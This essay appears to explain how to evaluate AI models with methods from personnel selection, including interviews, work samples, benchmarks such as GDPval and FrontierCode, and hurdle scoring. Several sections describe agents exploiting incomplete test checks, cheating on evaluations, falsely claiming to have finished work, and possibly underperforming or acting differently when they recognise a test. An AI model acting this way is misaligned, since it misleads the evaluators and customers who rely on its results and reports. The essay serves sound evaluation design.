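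In opinion research, pressing people who had answered "don't know" led to guesses and inflated answers. An evaluator who responds to a model's abstention with "Just give me your best answer" could likewise turn an honest reply into a bluff. It makes sense to score the first reply before asking a follow-up question, and to record separately whether the model abandons its abstention when pressed.

### Asking for supporting details

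Some employers ask applicants to support their answers on written questionnaires. Levashina, Morgeson and Campion (2012), in *Tell Me Some More*, tested this "elaboration" with 16,304 applicants for US government jobs who were filling in a questionnaire about their past experience. In a typical question, applicants reported how often they had read about other cultures, and those who answered anything other than "never" had to list the cultures and what they had read.

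Each applicant in the experiment got one extra question, chosen at random from four. Each question had a version with a request for details and a version without. Two had answers that could in principle be verified, such as how many times the applicant had helped a new colleague settle in. The other two had answers that were hard to verify, such as how often other people relied on the applicant's guidance in stressful situations.

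Asking for details lowered scores on hard-to-verify questions by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average applicant to about the 39th percentile. It lowered scores on verifiable questions by only 0.09, perhaps because applicants already felt accountable for those answers. Applicants also scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on verifiable questions overall, but those questions asked about different behaviors, and applicants may have helped new colleagues less often than they gave guidance.

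Earlier experiments had found much larger drops, of 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations. Their participants were volunteers with no job at stake, so some may have chosen lower answers to avoid having to elaborate. The government applicants had more reason to write the elaborations. They had also all received a warning that the employer might check their answers, which may have left less exaggeration for elaboration to remove.

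Lievens and Peeters (2008), in *Impact of elaboration on responding to situational judgment test items*, tried a similar method with 247 students, some of whom were told to fake. The test described situations from student life and asked the students how they would respond. Having to write down reasons for their answers reduced the effect of faking, but only for situations the students knew from experience. For those situations, it also reduced the share of fakers among the top scorers, which matters most to an employer who hires the highest scorers.

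Asking people to elaborate on their answers seems to make them claim less, but there is no good evidence that it helps employers choose better people. If everyone's score drops by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. Schmitt and colleagues (2003) found that elaboration made no practical difference to how well a questionnaire predicted students' performance, and the study of government applicants had no performance data.

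Asking for details is even less likely to help on its own with models. Levashina and colleagues suggest that writing down details makes people recall less flattering occasions and feel answerable for what they claim. Inventing details also takes people effort. A language model can list four cultures and four plausible books almost instantly, and it has no job to lose if one of the books turns out not to exist. The text-only X-ray model, for example, gave convincing explanations of images it had never seen.

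Asking for details can still work if someone checks the answers, and checking some of them may be enough. If a model supplies four references and has invented two, an evaluator who looks up two at random has a five-in-six chance of finding at least one fake. The best details to ask for are easy to check, such as a calculation or the page of a supplied document that supports a claim.

### Interviewing a model

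A person or a second model can interview a model and choose each follow-up question based on the previous answer. This lets the interviewer pursue a weak point that a fixed test would miss. But two models may then face questions of different difficulty, so their scores aren't comparable. The interviewer can also give the answer away. Asking "Have you considered when the contract starts?" shows the model what it overlooked, much as the stock follow-ups showed students what to emphasise.

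As a compromise, evaluators can write the follow-ups and the rules for using them in advance. Every model that gives a certain kind of answer then gets the same next question, and evaluators can still have an unscripted conversation afterwards to look for new problems.

A useful planned follow-up is to ask the model to apply a concept it has just defined. At the failure rates Mancoridis and colleagues found, an interviewer who asked only for a definition would have passed the models 94% of the time. Also asking for an example would have cut the pass rate to about 57%. Asking for three examples would cut it to about 20% if failures were independent, though a model that fails one task on a concept is probably more likely to fail the others.

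An evaluator can find some of a model's errors without an answer key. The evaluator asks the model to write an example of a concept, then starts a new conversation and asks whether the text is a valid example. If the model answers no, either the example or that answer is wrong, and possibly both.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants a model to check its accounts. The interviewer opens with a standard problem. A customer pays €12,000 on 1 October for twelve months of service, provided evenly from that day. How much of this counts as revenue for the year ending 31 December, and how should the company treat the rest?

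By the end of December the company has delivered three months of service, so €3,000 is revenue. The other €9,000 is a liability, because the company still owes the customer nine months of service. The evaluator writes the scoring anchors before seeing any answers:

- 5 points: gives €3,000 and explains that the remaining €9,000 is a liability
- 3 points: gives €3,000 but does not explain how to treat the rest, or treats it wrongly
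- 1 point: counts the whole €12,000 as revenue, or gives another wrong amount

An answer that begins with a lecture on the history of accounting gets no extra credit, however well the model writes.

The first follow-up asks for a checkable detail, the bookkeeping entries for both dates. On 1 October, cash and the liability should each rise by €12,000. On 31 December, €3,000 should move from the liability to revenue. The grader can confirm in seconds that the entries balance and leave a liability of €9,000. "Please explain your reasoning in more detail" would have produced a longer answer with much less evidence in it.

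Next, the interviewer changes the case so that the customer still pays on 1 October but the service starts on 1 December. The right answer is now €1,000 of revenue and a liability of €11,000. A model that has memorised the usual textbook problem, or that counts the months since the payment, will give €3,000 again. In a final version, the interviewer leaves out the start date, and the best reply is to ask for it.

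Current models would find this example easy, but the same design works for harder problems. A program can generate new amounts and dates for every test and calculate the answers, so leaked questions are of little use. The evaluator should score each stage separately, since a model that answers the opening question correctly but fails the changed case has a different weakness from one that gets the opening question wrong.

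### Rewording and repeating the questions

An interviewer can also reword a question to see whether the answer changes. For example, GPT-OSS seldom identified an invented term as real, but often defined the term when the question assumed it was real.

Job applicants remember what they said earlier and can keep a false story consistent. An evaluator can prevent a model from drawing on its earlier answers by asking each version of a question in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off. If a model hasn't learned a date and picks at random from ten plausible years, two answers from separate conversations will agree 10% of the time, and three will all agree 1% of the time.

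But guesses are seldom that random. A model that favours one wrong year 80% of the time will repeat it in two conversations at least 64% of the time. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that withheld an answer unless two independent attempts agreed. By calculation from their results, this raised the share of GPT-5's answers that were right from about 53% to 75%, but raised Claude Opus 4.5's only from about 55% to 63%, so more than a third of the answers Claude gave twice were still wrong. Disagreement between answers is therefore a good reason for suspicion, but agreement is only weak evidence that the model is right.

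Repeating an interview also shows how reliable a model is. An employer usually sees an applicant answer a question once and can't tell whether that answer is typical. An evaluator can put the changed accounting case to a model 20 times. If the model gets it right 14 times, its success rate on that case is about 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. But the evaluator learns little about other problems from these repeats, so it is usually better to focus on new cases and repeat each one a few times. The evaluator should report the average result instead of the best one, because a customer can't choose which attempt they get.

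## Work-sample tests for people and for AI agents

In a work sample, the evaluator gives the candidate a piece of the job and scores the result. To test a model on accounting, the evaluator could have it go through a ledger with thousands of entries, find the invoice that someone booked twice, and hand over books that another accountant can use. A model that works out the right revenue figure in an interview has answered a question about accounting without doing any of this work.

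### Building a work sample

The designer of a work-sample test starts with a job analysis, which lists the tasks that make up a job and how much each one matters. For a 1972 test of maintenance mechanics at a food company, J. E. Campion chose four tasks: installing pulleys and belts, repairing a gearbox, installing and aligning a motor, and fitting a metal sleeve into a sprocket. Smith (1991), in *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*, reports that scores on this test were related to supervisors' ratings of the mechanics' accuracy, use of tools and overall ability, but the same mechanics' scores on written tests were not.

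Every candidate gets the same materials, tools and time, and the designer decides in advance how to score the work. In one test, telephone operators handled a steady stream of calls for an hour. Supervisors had a list of the steps for each call, underlined any that the operator got wrong or left out, and rated each call as a whole from 1 to 5. The final score combined the share of steps done correctly, the amount and complexity of the work, and the average rating, so an operator who made a good impression would still lose points for skipping steps.

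A company that wants a model to check its accounts could test candidates on last year's ledger, in which its accountants have since found 20 errors. It would give every model the same files, software, and limit on time or computing costs. If a model flags 18 of the errors and six correct entries, it has missed two errors and wasted some of an accountant's time. The company can count these results without judging how well the model describes its work.

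Employers who plan to train people can use a trainability test instead, in which an instructor teaches a task and the candidate then does it unaided. For a model, the equivalent would be supplying the company's accounting manual before the test.

A test can closely resemble a job and still fail to predict performance. In 1971, Inskeep studied three tests for sewing machine operators, one of which used a production machine run at a lower speed. The correlations between test scores and the operators' earnings were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08.

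### How well work samples predict job performance

The older validity estimate of 0.54 comes from a 1984 review by Hunter and Hunter, who did not list the studies behind it. Other early reviews had included studies with serious flaws. For *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth, Bobko and McFarland (2005) checked the older literature and excluded unsuitable studies.

Some of the excluded tests were written tests of job knowledge rather than work samples. Other studies had compared only the highest and lowest thirds of a group, and leaving out the people in the middle inflates the correlation. In still others, the person who rated job performance had also run the work sample or knew its results. Six correlations with this last flaw averaged 0.69.

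The remaining studies had an average validity of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for noise in the measures of job performance. Sackett and colleagues use 0.33 as their revised figure. At 0.33, the higher scorer of two random candidates is the better worker about 61% of the time. At 0.69 it would be 74%, so the flawed studies would make the test look far more useful than it is. An evaluator could easily repeat the mistake with AI models by asking a manager who knows the leaderboard to rate the models' work.

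Roth, Bobko and McFarland couldn't correct for range restriction because too few studies reported the necessary figures. They also found only one correlation from applicants, since nearly all the studies had tested people already in the job. The true correlation for applicants could therefore be somewhat different, but there is little reason to expect it to be as high as the earlier 0.54.

### Situational judgment tests

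A situational judgment test describes a problem at work and asks the candidate to choose among several responses. It falls between an interview and a work sample. The situations can be realistic, but candidates only say what they would do.

The difference between choosing a good response and carrying it out seems to matter. Roth, Bobko and McFarland found a correlation of only 0.13 between situational judgment tests and work samples, although they had just three results. Someone who picks the best response to an angry customer may not be much better than others at calming one down.

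*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind for language models. Experts wrote 20 situations that a police officer might face, each with six reasonable responses that reflected different personality traits, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness. A language model then produced versions that varied in urgency, threat and ambiguity. The researchers asked models, mainly the small Gemma 3 4B, to answer as invented police officers, and analysed about 4 million responses.

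The models' choices in the police situations predicted their results on other tests better than their answers to a personality questionnaire did. Agreeableness measured from those choices had a correlation of 0.70 with scores on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for agreeableness measured by the questionnaire. This fits the earlier evidence that models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour poorly.

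But the police test measures tendencies, not skill. All six responses are reasonable, so a model can't fail. The researchers compared the results only with those of other question-and-answer tests, so the comparison doesn't show how a model would behave when doing police work. Each situation ended after one answer, whereas an officer has to deal with whatever happens next.

An evaluator could write questions that have wrong answers, such as what to do when an email that seems to come from a supplier asks the company to pay future invoices into a new bank account. A model may correctly answer that it would phone the supplier on a number already on file. The evaluator could then give the same model access to a copy of the payment system, put a similar email in its inbox, and see whether it changes the account details without checking.

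### Typical and maximum performance

Candidates usually know that a work sample is a test, and they may work harder during it than on an ordinary day. In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli distinguished maximum performance, what people can do, from typical performance, what they will do day to day. People show maximum performance when they know that someone is evaluating them, they accept an instruction to do their best, and the test is short enough for them to stay focused.

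Klehe and Anderson, in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this idea with 138 students who spent 90 minutes comparing prices on the websites of two computer hardware shops. Eight other students had left early because they found the work too boring or strenuous. Students worked harder under the maximum-performance conditions, where skill and knowledge predicted their performance better and differences in effort mattered less.

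A short work sample may therefore show who can do the job but not who will keep doing it properly. *The Relationship Between Typical and Maximum Performance* (2012), a meta-analysis, reports a correlation of 0.42 between typical and maximum performance. At that correlation, if two workers are picked at random, the one who does better at their best also does better on ordinary days only about 64% of the time. The sewing tests might have failed partly because they measured speed over a short exercise, while earnings depend on speed over whole working days.

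A language model's behaviour can depend on whether it recognises a test. It might check its work more carefully or report more honestly than it would for a customer, so the test would overestimate its typical performance. It might also look for ways to exploit the scoring, or deliberately do badly. An evaluator who suspects that a model has recognised a test therefore doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low.

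Evaluators can measure something closer to typical performance by reversing the three conditions. They can use realistic files with no mention of a test, leave out instructions to try hard, and average the results of many long tasks. They can also compare announced and disguised versions of a task, although similar results could mean that the model recognised both as tests.

### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, applies the work-sample method to office jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, covering 44 occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. The tasks require work products such as documents, spreadsheets and presentations. In one, an audio technician must draw a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone, amplifier and speaker in the right place.

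Other experts then compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, they judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025.

This measure counts ties in the model's favour, so a model that equalled the professionals would score above 50%. If two equally good workers tied in a tenth of the comparisons, each would win 45% and score 55%. GPT-5.2 scored well above that, but the experts still preferred the professional's work in 29.1% of comparisons.

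More recent results come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a version that compares models with each other. Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about ±26 points, so the order of these three could easily be due to chance. A lead of 10 points implies winning only about 51% of comparisons.

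Those scores don't show how the models compare with professionals, since no professional's work is on the scale. They also come close to measuring maximum performance, because the top models ran at their highest effort settings. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,830 at its highest setting and 1,753 at the next one down. The gap implies that the model's work at the higher setting would beat its work at the lower one about 61% of the time. A customer who plans to use a cheaper setting should look for results at that setting.

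### The Remote Labor Index

Freelance projects are a harder test. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the work took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project. It was worth about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 per project.

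Human evaluators compare each AI agent's product with one by a paid professional. The main measure is the automation rate. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines it as the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

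The best result rose from about six projects to about 39 in nine months. Newer models have since come out, so the best agent today may well do better. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differed by only about five projects, too few to show which is better at freelance work.

In autumn 2025, the best models matched or beat professionals in nearly half of GDPval's comparisons but in only one in 40 freelance projects. Both tests use real work and human judges, but their tasks differ in subject, length and the kind of product required. Either figure alone could have given a very misleading impression of how much paid work AI could do.

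In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are clearly specified and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole jobs. A freelancer also has to find out what a vague client wants and notice when the client has asked for the wrong thing.

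### FrontierCode

Software is well suited to work samples because a program can test the product automatically. But code can pass every test and still be too untidy, or too unlike the rest of a project, for the project's maintainers to accept. FrontierCode, a benchmark by the coding company Cognition, is meant to measure whether maintainers would merge an agent's change.

More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped build the first version, and each of its 150 tasks took about 40 hours of work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that a maintainer wrote for the task, including criteria such as style and whether the change breaks anything else. Some of the criteria are "blockers", faults serious enough for a maintainer to reject the change.

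Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that FrontierCode wrongly accepts bad code changes 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro, an earlier benchmark. The figure comes from the company that built the new test, but a rubric plausibly catches faults that automatic tests miss.

Cognition launched version 2.0, which has 132 private tasks, in October 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's comparison. Maintainers wrote the standard before seeing the agents' work, so an agent can still make a mistake that the standard doesn't cover.

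### Passing a work sample without doing the work

Such gaps let a model pass a work sample without doing the work. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) looked for these gaps in all 25 public "Integration" tasks of APEX-SWE, a benchmark of software jobs. In these tasks, an agent has to connect different business and cloud services.

In one task, the agent has to write a script that uploads users.csv, a list of users, to a folder in a simulated version of Amazon's cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and that it puts a non-empty file in the right place and in the right format. None compares the uploaded file with users.csv.

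Hua and colleagues deliberately wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five dummy users instead of the real ones, another uploaded only the first row of the list, and the third scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests, as did the benchmark's own correct solution. They then added a single check that the uploaded rows matched users.csv. The correct script still passed, and the three faulty ones failed.

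Another task asks for an archive of customer-support tickets. A script can pass all 14 tests without accessing the ticket system if it uploads a table with headings but no rows and reports that it archived zero tickets.

The tests fully checked the product against its source in 12 of the 25 tasks, partly in ten and not at all in three. In the other 13 tasks, an agent could therefore alter or leave out some of the source data and still pass. Hua and colleagues confirmed this for two tasks by running faulty scripts and relied on reading the test code for the rest. A second researcher rated the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of the 25, and the team settled the other four by discussing the written definitions.

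The audit shows what an agent could do undetected, but not whether any agent has done it. Still, the gaps in the checks are in tasks where agents might well take shortcuts. Of the 13 tasks with incomplete checks, 11 require a collection of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks require a single record or value. Copying a long list accurately is tedious, and the agents in OverclaimBench often failed to finish long reviews and then claimed they had.

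Human graders can miss requirements too. One GDPval task is to create a tool for assessing the risk of giving federal grants to different applicants. Its public rubric has 54 points and covers headings, length and citations, but Hua and colleagues noticed that it omits the task's requirement that the tool work for every type of applicant. A neat document that suits only universities might not lose any points for leaving out other applicants.

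The researchers recommend listing everything the task requires next to everything the grading checks. If the grading ignores a stated requirement, the evaluator should either add a check or make a narrower claim about what the score shows. Without the extra check in the upload task, the evaluator can claim only that the agent can write a script that puts a file in the right place.

Some benchmarks already check agents' work against its sources. Artificial Analysis' version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey gives no credit to a document that contains a serious fabrication, even if it meets every rubric criterion. When a task involves writing a script, an evaluator could also run the script on a file the agent has never seen. A script that works only on the original file, or that uploads dummy data, would then fail.

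### How often agents cheat

An agent can pass an incomplete test by mistake, or it can find out how the test works and exploit it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that cheats can appear to have solved a hard problem when it has only found a weakness in the test.

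Models differ greatly in how often they do this. Gray Swan, a security startup, published results for 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates come from only 25 scenarios and may not apply to other kinds of work. But differences this large could reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent can complete 55 of 100 tasks and never cheats. Another can complete only 40, but cheats undetected on half of the remaining 60. The second agent scores 70 and ranks well above the first.

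How often a model cheats also can't be inferred from how honestly it answers questions. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions that it couldn't answer correctly, yet it cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios. An evaluator therefore needs to measure the two separately.

Evaluators can guard against cheating by keeping the answers and the grading code where the agent can't reach them. They should also read the logs for a sample of the agent's successes, not just its failures, because successful cheating looks like a pass.

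### Who chooses the files

A work sample can be too easy even if the agent is honest and the grading is thorough, because someone usually selects the files for each task, which is part of the job. *WorkWorlds* (Hua and Lian, 2026) compares this to the difference between a candidate who solves a case in an interview and an employee who has to find the relevant information in a company's systems.

To measure the effect, they reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from records that a real company had donated. Two experts with more than ten years in the industry wrote tasks about real events, such as an audit of a change of supplier, and merged them into a set of eight. Each expert also selected the files that an agent would need for every task. The selections contained between seven and 11 files, while some of the employees involved had access to 775.

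Three agents then did the tasks, sometimes with an expert's selection and sometimes with everything the employee could see. The instructions, grading and computing budget stayed the same. The table shows the share of grading criteria each agent met, over 192 runs in total.

| Agent | With an expert's selection | With everything the employee could see |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 79.5% |
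| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.7% | 59.7% |
| All three | 76.7% | 68.0% |

The agents' main difficulty was finding the right files. They read the necessary evidence for 90.4% of the criteria when an expert had selected the files, and for 72.8% when they had to search for themselves. Once they had read the evidence, they met a similar share of those criteria in both conditions (82.7% and 84.2%).

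The selections also affected the comparison between agents. Grok gained about twice as much from them as the other two did, so its gap to Claude shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7. Switching from one expert's files to the other's changed a task's result by 6.6 points on average. An agent's score therefore depends partly on who prepared the test, much as an applicant's result can depend on who conducts an unstructured interview.

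The experiment's main weakness is that it used only eight tasks, all from one company, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to about 16 points. In one task, agents did 13 points worse with the experts' files. GPT-5.6 Sol graded much of the work, including its own. However, experts who rechecked 240 of the grades agreed with 93.8% of them, and the model ranked its own work last.

A company with its own records can avoid the problem by giving the agent the same access as the employee who would otherwise do the task. The test should run on a copy of the company's systems so that a mistake doesn't reach a real customer or supplier.

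### Cost, coverage and shelf life

Realistic tests take a lot of time to build and grade. The first version of FrontierCode took about 6,000 hours to build, at 40 hours per task, which is roughly three years of work for one person. Grading adds more hours whenever experts have to read long documents or watch videos. OPM's *Work Samples and Simulations*, guidance from the US government's personnel office, advises employers to save work samples for critical skills and small numbers of candidates. AI evaluators have an advantage because they can give the same task to many models once they have built it.

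High costs limit the number of tasks, and so the range of work that a test covers. GDPval has 1,320 tasks, but only 30 per occupation. If a model succeeds on 21 of the 30 tasks for accountants, its success rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish the model from one that succeeds on 19 or 23.

Evaluators can test more tasks if the tasks are simpler. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. But they included only tasks that a language model can handle as text, so the study leaves out work such as the 3D design and animation in the Remote Labor Index.

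Work samples also go out of date. OPM gives the example of a typing test on a typewriter after an office has switched to word processors. The people who take a test also change. In the 1970s, Siegel and Bergman taught US Navy recruits short tasks, such as cutting gaskets, and tested how well they had learned them. The scores helped predict the recruits' performance nine months later but not at 18 months, when the Navy's ordinary written tests predicted almost every measure. The groups were small, with 54 recruits at the first follow-up and 34 at the second, but the later result suggests that early skill at a few specific tasks matters less once people have had time to learn the job.

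A test for AI models can become outdated within months because newer agents do better at the tasks and published tasks can leak into training data. Cognition replaced the first version of FrontierCode less than five months after its release. An evaluator can slow this down by keeping tasks private, as FrontierCode 2.0 does, but outsiders then can't check the grading for mistakes the way Hua and colleagues did with APEX-SWE's public tasks.

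In research on people, structured interviews predict job performance better on average than work samples do, even though work samples are more realistic. Interviews also usually cost less to prepare. The case for work samples is probably stronger for models, since they can often explain things they fail to apply. A work sample tests the application directly, as long as the grading covers the whole product.

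The cheapest realistic tasks may be ones a company has already completed. Accountants who corrected last year's ledger, for example, have done most of the work of building a test, and they know which errors mattered. The ledger is private, so it is unlikely to be in a model's training data, and next year's ledger can supply new tasks.

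## Combining the methods and checking that they predict real work

A company that builds a test from its own ledgers is already doing much of what Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, recommended in November 2025. In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Mollick argued that organisations should choose a model as carefully as they would hire someone who advises many of their staff. Despite its title, the essay mostly recommends a work-sample test, in which organisations write realistic tasks based on their own work, run each one several times, have experts grade the results, compare models head to head, and repeat the exercise several times a year as new models come out.

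One part is closer to an interview. Mollick asked several models to rate, from 1 to 10, the viability of a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and repeated the question ten times with each model. He would have given it a 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but the models differed widely from one another. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings. The question has no answer key, so the ratings can't be used to rank models by ability, but a company that wants cautious advice would want to know which models tend to rate ideas highly.

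A company can add two checks that Mollick's proposal lacks: whether a model's report of its own work is true, and whether the model that wins the test also does better on the job.

### An example: reviewing supplier contracts

The following assessment is an invented, untested example. A manufacturer signs about 600 supplier contracts a year and wants a model to review each one before its lawyers do.

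OPM's *Designing a Competency-Based Assessment Strategy Aligned to the Job Analysis*, a hiring guide for US government agencies, asks managers to confirm the essential tasks in the job analysis, decide which skills a new employee needs on the first day, and give examples of strong and barely adequate work. For the contracts, the lawyers might list four tasks: finding terms such as renewal dates and liability limits, comparing them with company policy, noticing missing clauses, and passing unclear cases to a lawyer.

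They should also state how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false alarm wastes ten minutes of a lawyer's time, while an overlooked clause that makes the company liable for unlimited damages could cost millions. A false report that the model read every annex is especially dangerous because it gives the lawyers a reason not to check the annexes themselves.

OPM recommends starting with tests that place little burden on applicants, and it allows self-assessments only for deciding who meets the minimum qualifications. The manufacturer could likewise ask how long a document each model accepts, since it can verify the answer, and skip asking whether the model is good at contracts.

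| Stage | What the model does | Minimum to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Answers 60 questions about supplied contracts and 60 about clauses that the contracts don't contain | At least 54 right answers and at most 2 invented clauses |
| Work sample | Reviews 40 of last year's contracts, three times each | Finds 90% of the serious problems, with at most 2 false claims about its own work in 120 reports |
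| Trial period | Reviews 150 new contracts alongside the lawyers | Finds at least as many serious problems as the lawyers' first reading, with no false claims about its own work |

The screening stage is a structured interview that a program can score. Half the questions are foils, such as one about the notice period in clause 14.3 of a contract that ends at clause 12. The prompt states the scoring rubric, including that a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. A model that invents clauses 10% of the time would stay within the limit of two invented answers only about 5% of the time, while one that invents them 1% of the time would do so about 98% of the time. Models must also give 54 right answers, which eliminates those that pass the foils by declining every question.

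For the work sample, the lawyers choose contracts whose problems they already know. The requirement is 90% because the lawyers themselves found 90% of the serious problems on first reading. Each model gets the same access to the filing system as the employee who would otherwise do the job. Graders see a plain list of the model's findings without its name or prose, and a program compares the model's list of what it read with the log. Before the test, someone checks that the scoring covers everything the task requires, since gaps would let a model pass without doing the work.

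During the trial, the lawyers finish reviewing each contract before they open the model's report, so the report can't influence them. Even if none of the 150 reports contains a false claim, the true rate could still be as high as 2%. The lawyers should therefore keep checking a random sample after the trial, perhaps one contract in ten.

Another company might reasonably choose different limits. eCampusOntario's *A Practical Approach to Setting Cut-off Scores* advises employers to write down their reasons for a cut-off while they still remember them. Writing them down before anyone sees the results also makes it harder to move the limit to suit a favourite.

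### Minimum scores or a combined score

Hiring specialists call this design a multiple-hurdle system. USA Staffing's *Multiple Hurdles Guide* explains that only applicants who meet the criteria at one stage go on to the next, so the employer saves its most expensive tests for the best candidates. Suppose the screening costs €100 per model, the work sample €4,000 and the trial €20,000. Running all three on ten models would cost €241,000. If four models pass the screening and only the best of them gets a trial, the total is €37,000.

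The alternative is a compensatory rule, which adds the scores so that strengths offset weaknesses. Ock and Oswald (2018) compared the two approaches in a computer simulation in *The Utility of Personnel Selection Decisions*. They found that compensatory selection led to higher expected job performance than hurdles in most conditions, although hurdles cost less. Hurdles waste information because they reject a candidate who misses one cut-off by a single point, however well that candidate would have done on the rest. Each hurdle also gives a good candidate another chance to fail through bad luck. A good model with a 90% chance of passing each of three stages has only a 73% chance of passing all three, if luck at one stage is unrelated to luck at the others.

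A compensatory rule can hide a serious weakness. Paul Spector's *Equations or Hurdles in Selection* gives the example of a job that needs six critical skills, where an applicant who is excellent at one might be hired despite lacking another. Spector adds that more of a skill isn't always better: a bank teller has to balance a drawer at the end of the day, but a PhD in mathematics would not help.

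Suppose Model A scores 96 for its interview answers, 84 for its work sample and 45 for reporting truthfully on its own work. Model B scores 74, 72 and 76. A has the higher average, 75 to 74, so a compensatory rule would choose it. A minimum of 70 on each measure would reject A and keep B.

A minimum score is the better rule for bluffing. A false report does more damage than an ordinary error because it makes other errors harder to notice, and bluffing may have raised some of a model's high scores. A company shouldn't let those scores offset the points that the model lost for making things up. For speed, clarity and the number of minor problems found, a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. The manufacturer could therefore set minimums for truthful reporting and finding serious problems, and rank the models that pass by a combined score.

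There are also rules in between. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, rate how well a model suits a task with the formula

S = (Σ wₖ · θₖᵖ)^(1/p)

Here θₖ is the model's level on capability k, wₖ is the importance of that capability for the task, and the weights add up to 1. The number p determines how far strengths offset weaknesses. A model with levels of 9 and 1 on two equally important capabilities scores 5, the ordinary average, when p = 1. As p approaches 0, the score falls to 3, and as p goes towards minus infinity, it approaches 1, the weaker level. The evaluator has to choose p by judging how the job works.

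### What a second method adds

Suppose that an employer combines two methods with validities r₁ and r₂, and that candidates' scores on them have a correlation of r₁₂. With the best possible weights, the validity of the combination is

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)]

Structured interviews have a validity of 0.42 and work samples 0.33. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between them, their combined validity is about 0.47. Of two randomly chosen candidates, the one who scores higher is the better worker 64% of the time with the interview alone and 66% of the time with both methods.

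The gain from a second test is small, but adding several methods can produce a larger one. Sackett and colleagues calculated that six common methods together reach a validity of 0.61, which corresponds to 71%. The six were structured interviews, mental ability tests, situational judgment tests, integrity tests, questionnaires about a person's past, and questionnaires about conscientiousness. Leaving out the mental ability tests lowered the validity only to 0.56, because the other methods covered most of what they contributed.

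The gain from combining the methods depends on how strongly their scores correlate. If the interview and work sample scores were uncorrelated, their combined validity would be 0.53. If their correlation were 0.7, the combined validity would be 0.42, so the work sample would add almost nothing to the forecast.

The value of adding a second method also depends on the weights. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (*Journal of Applied Psychology*, 2017) points out that research usually assumes the best possible weights, while employers often weight methods equally or use them as hurdles. It shows that a second method can then add nothing, or even make the forecast worse. For example, a structured interview has a validity of 0.42 and an unstructured interview has a validity of 0.19. If their scores have a correlation of 0.3, averaging the two equally gives a validity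 of 0.38, which is lower than that of the structured interview alone. Similarly, an evaluator who gives a friendly chat with the model the same weight as a careful test may end up with a worse forecast than the test alone would give.

All these validities come from studies of people, and nobody knows the corresponding figures for models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, using the same scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as claiming to measure the same thing. When the researchers classified format only by whether a language model did the grading, a shared subject no longer predicted agreement at all.

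Two tests may therefore agree because the same kind of grader favors the same kind of answer. If a grading model that rewards polish scored both the interview and the work sample, a model that bluffed its way through one would probably pass the other. The second method should be scored on a different basis. In the contracts example, the screening is scored with an answer key, and the work sample is scored using logs and lawyers' earlier findings.

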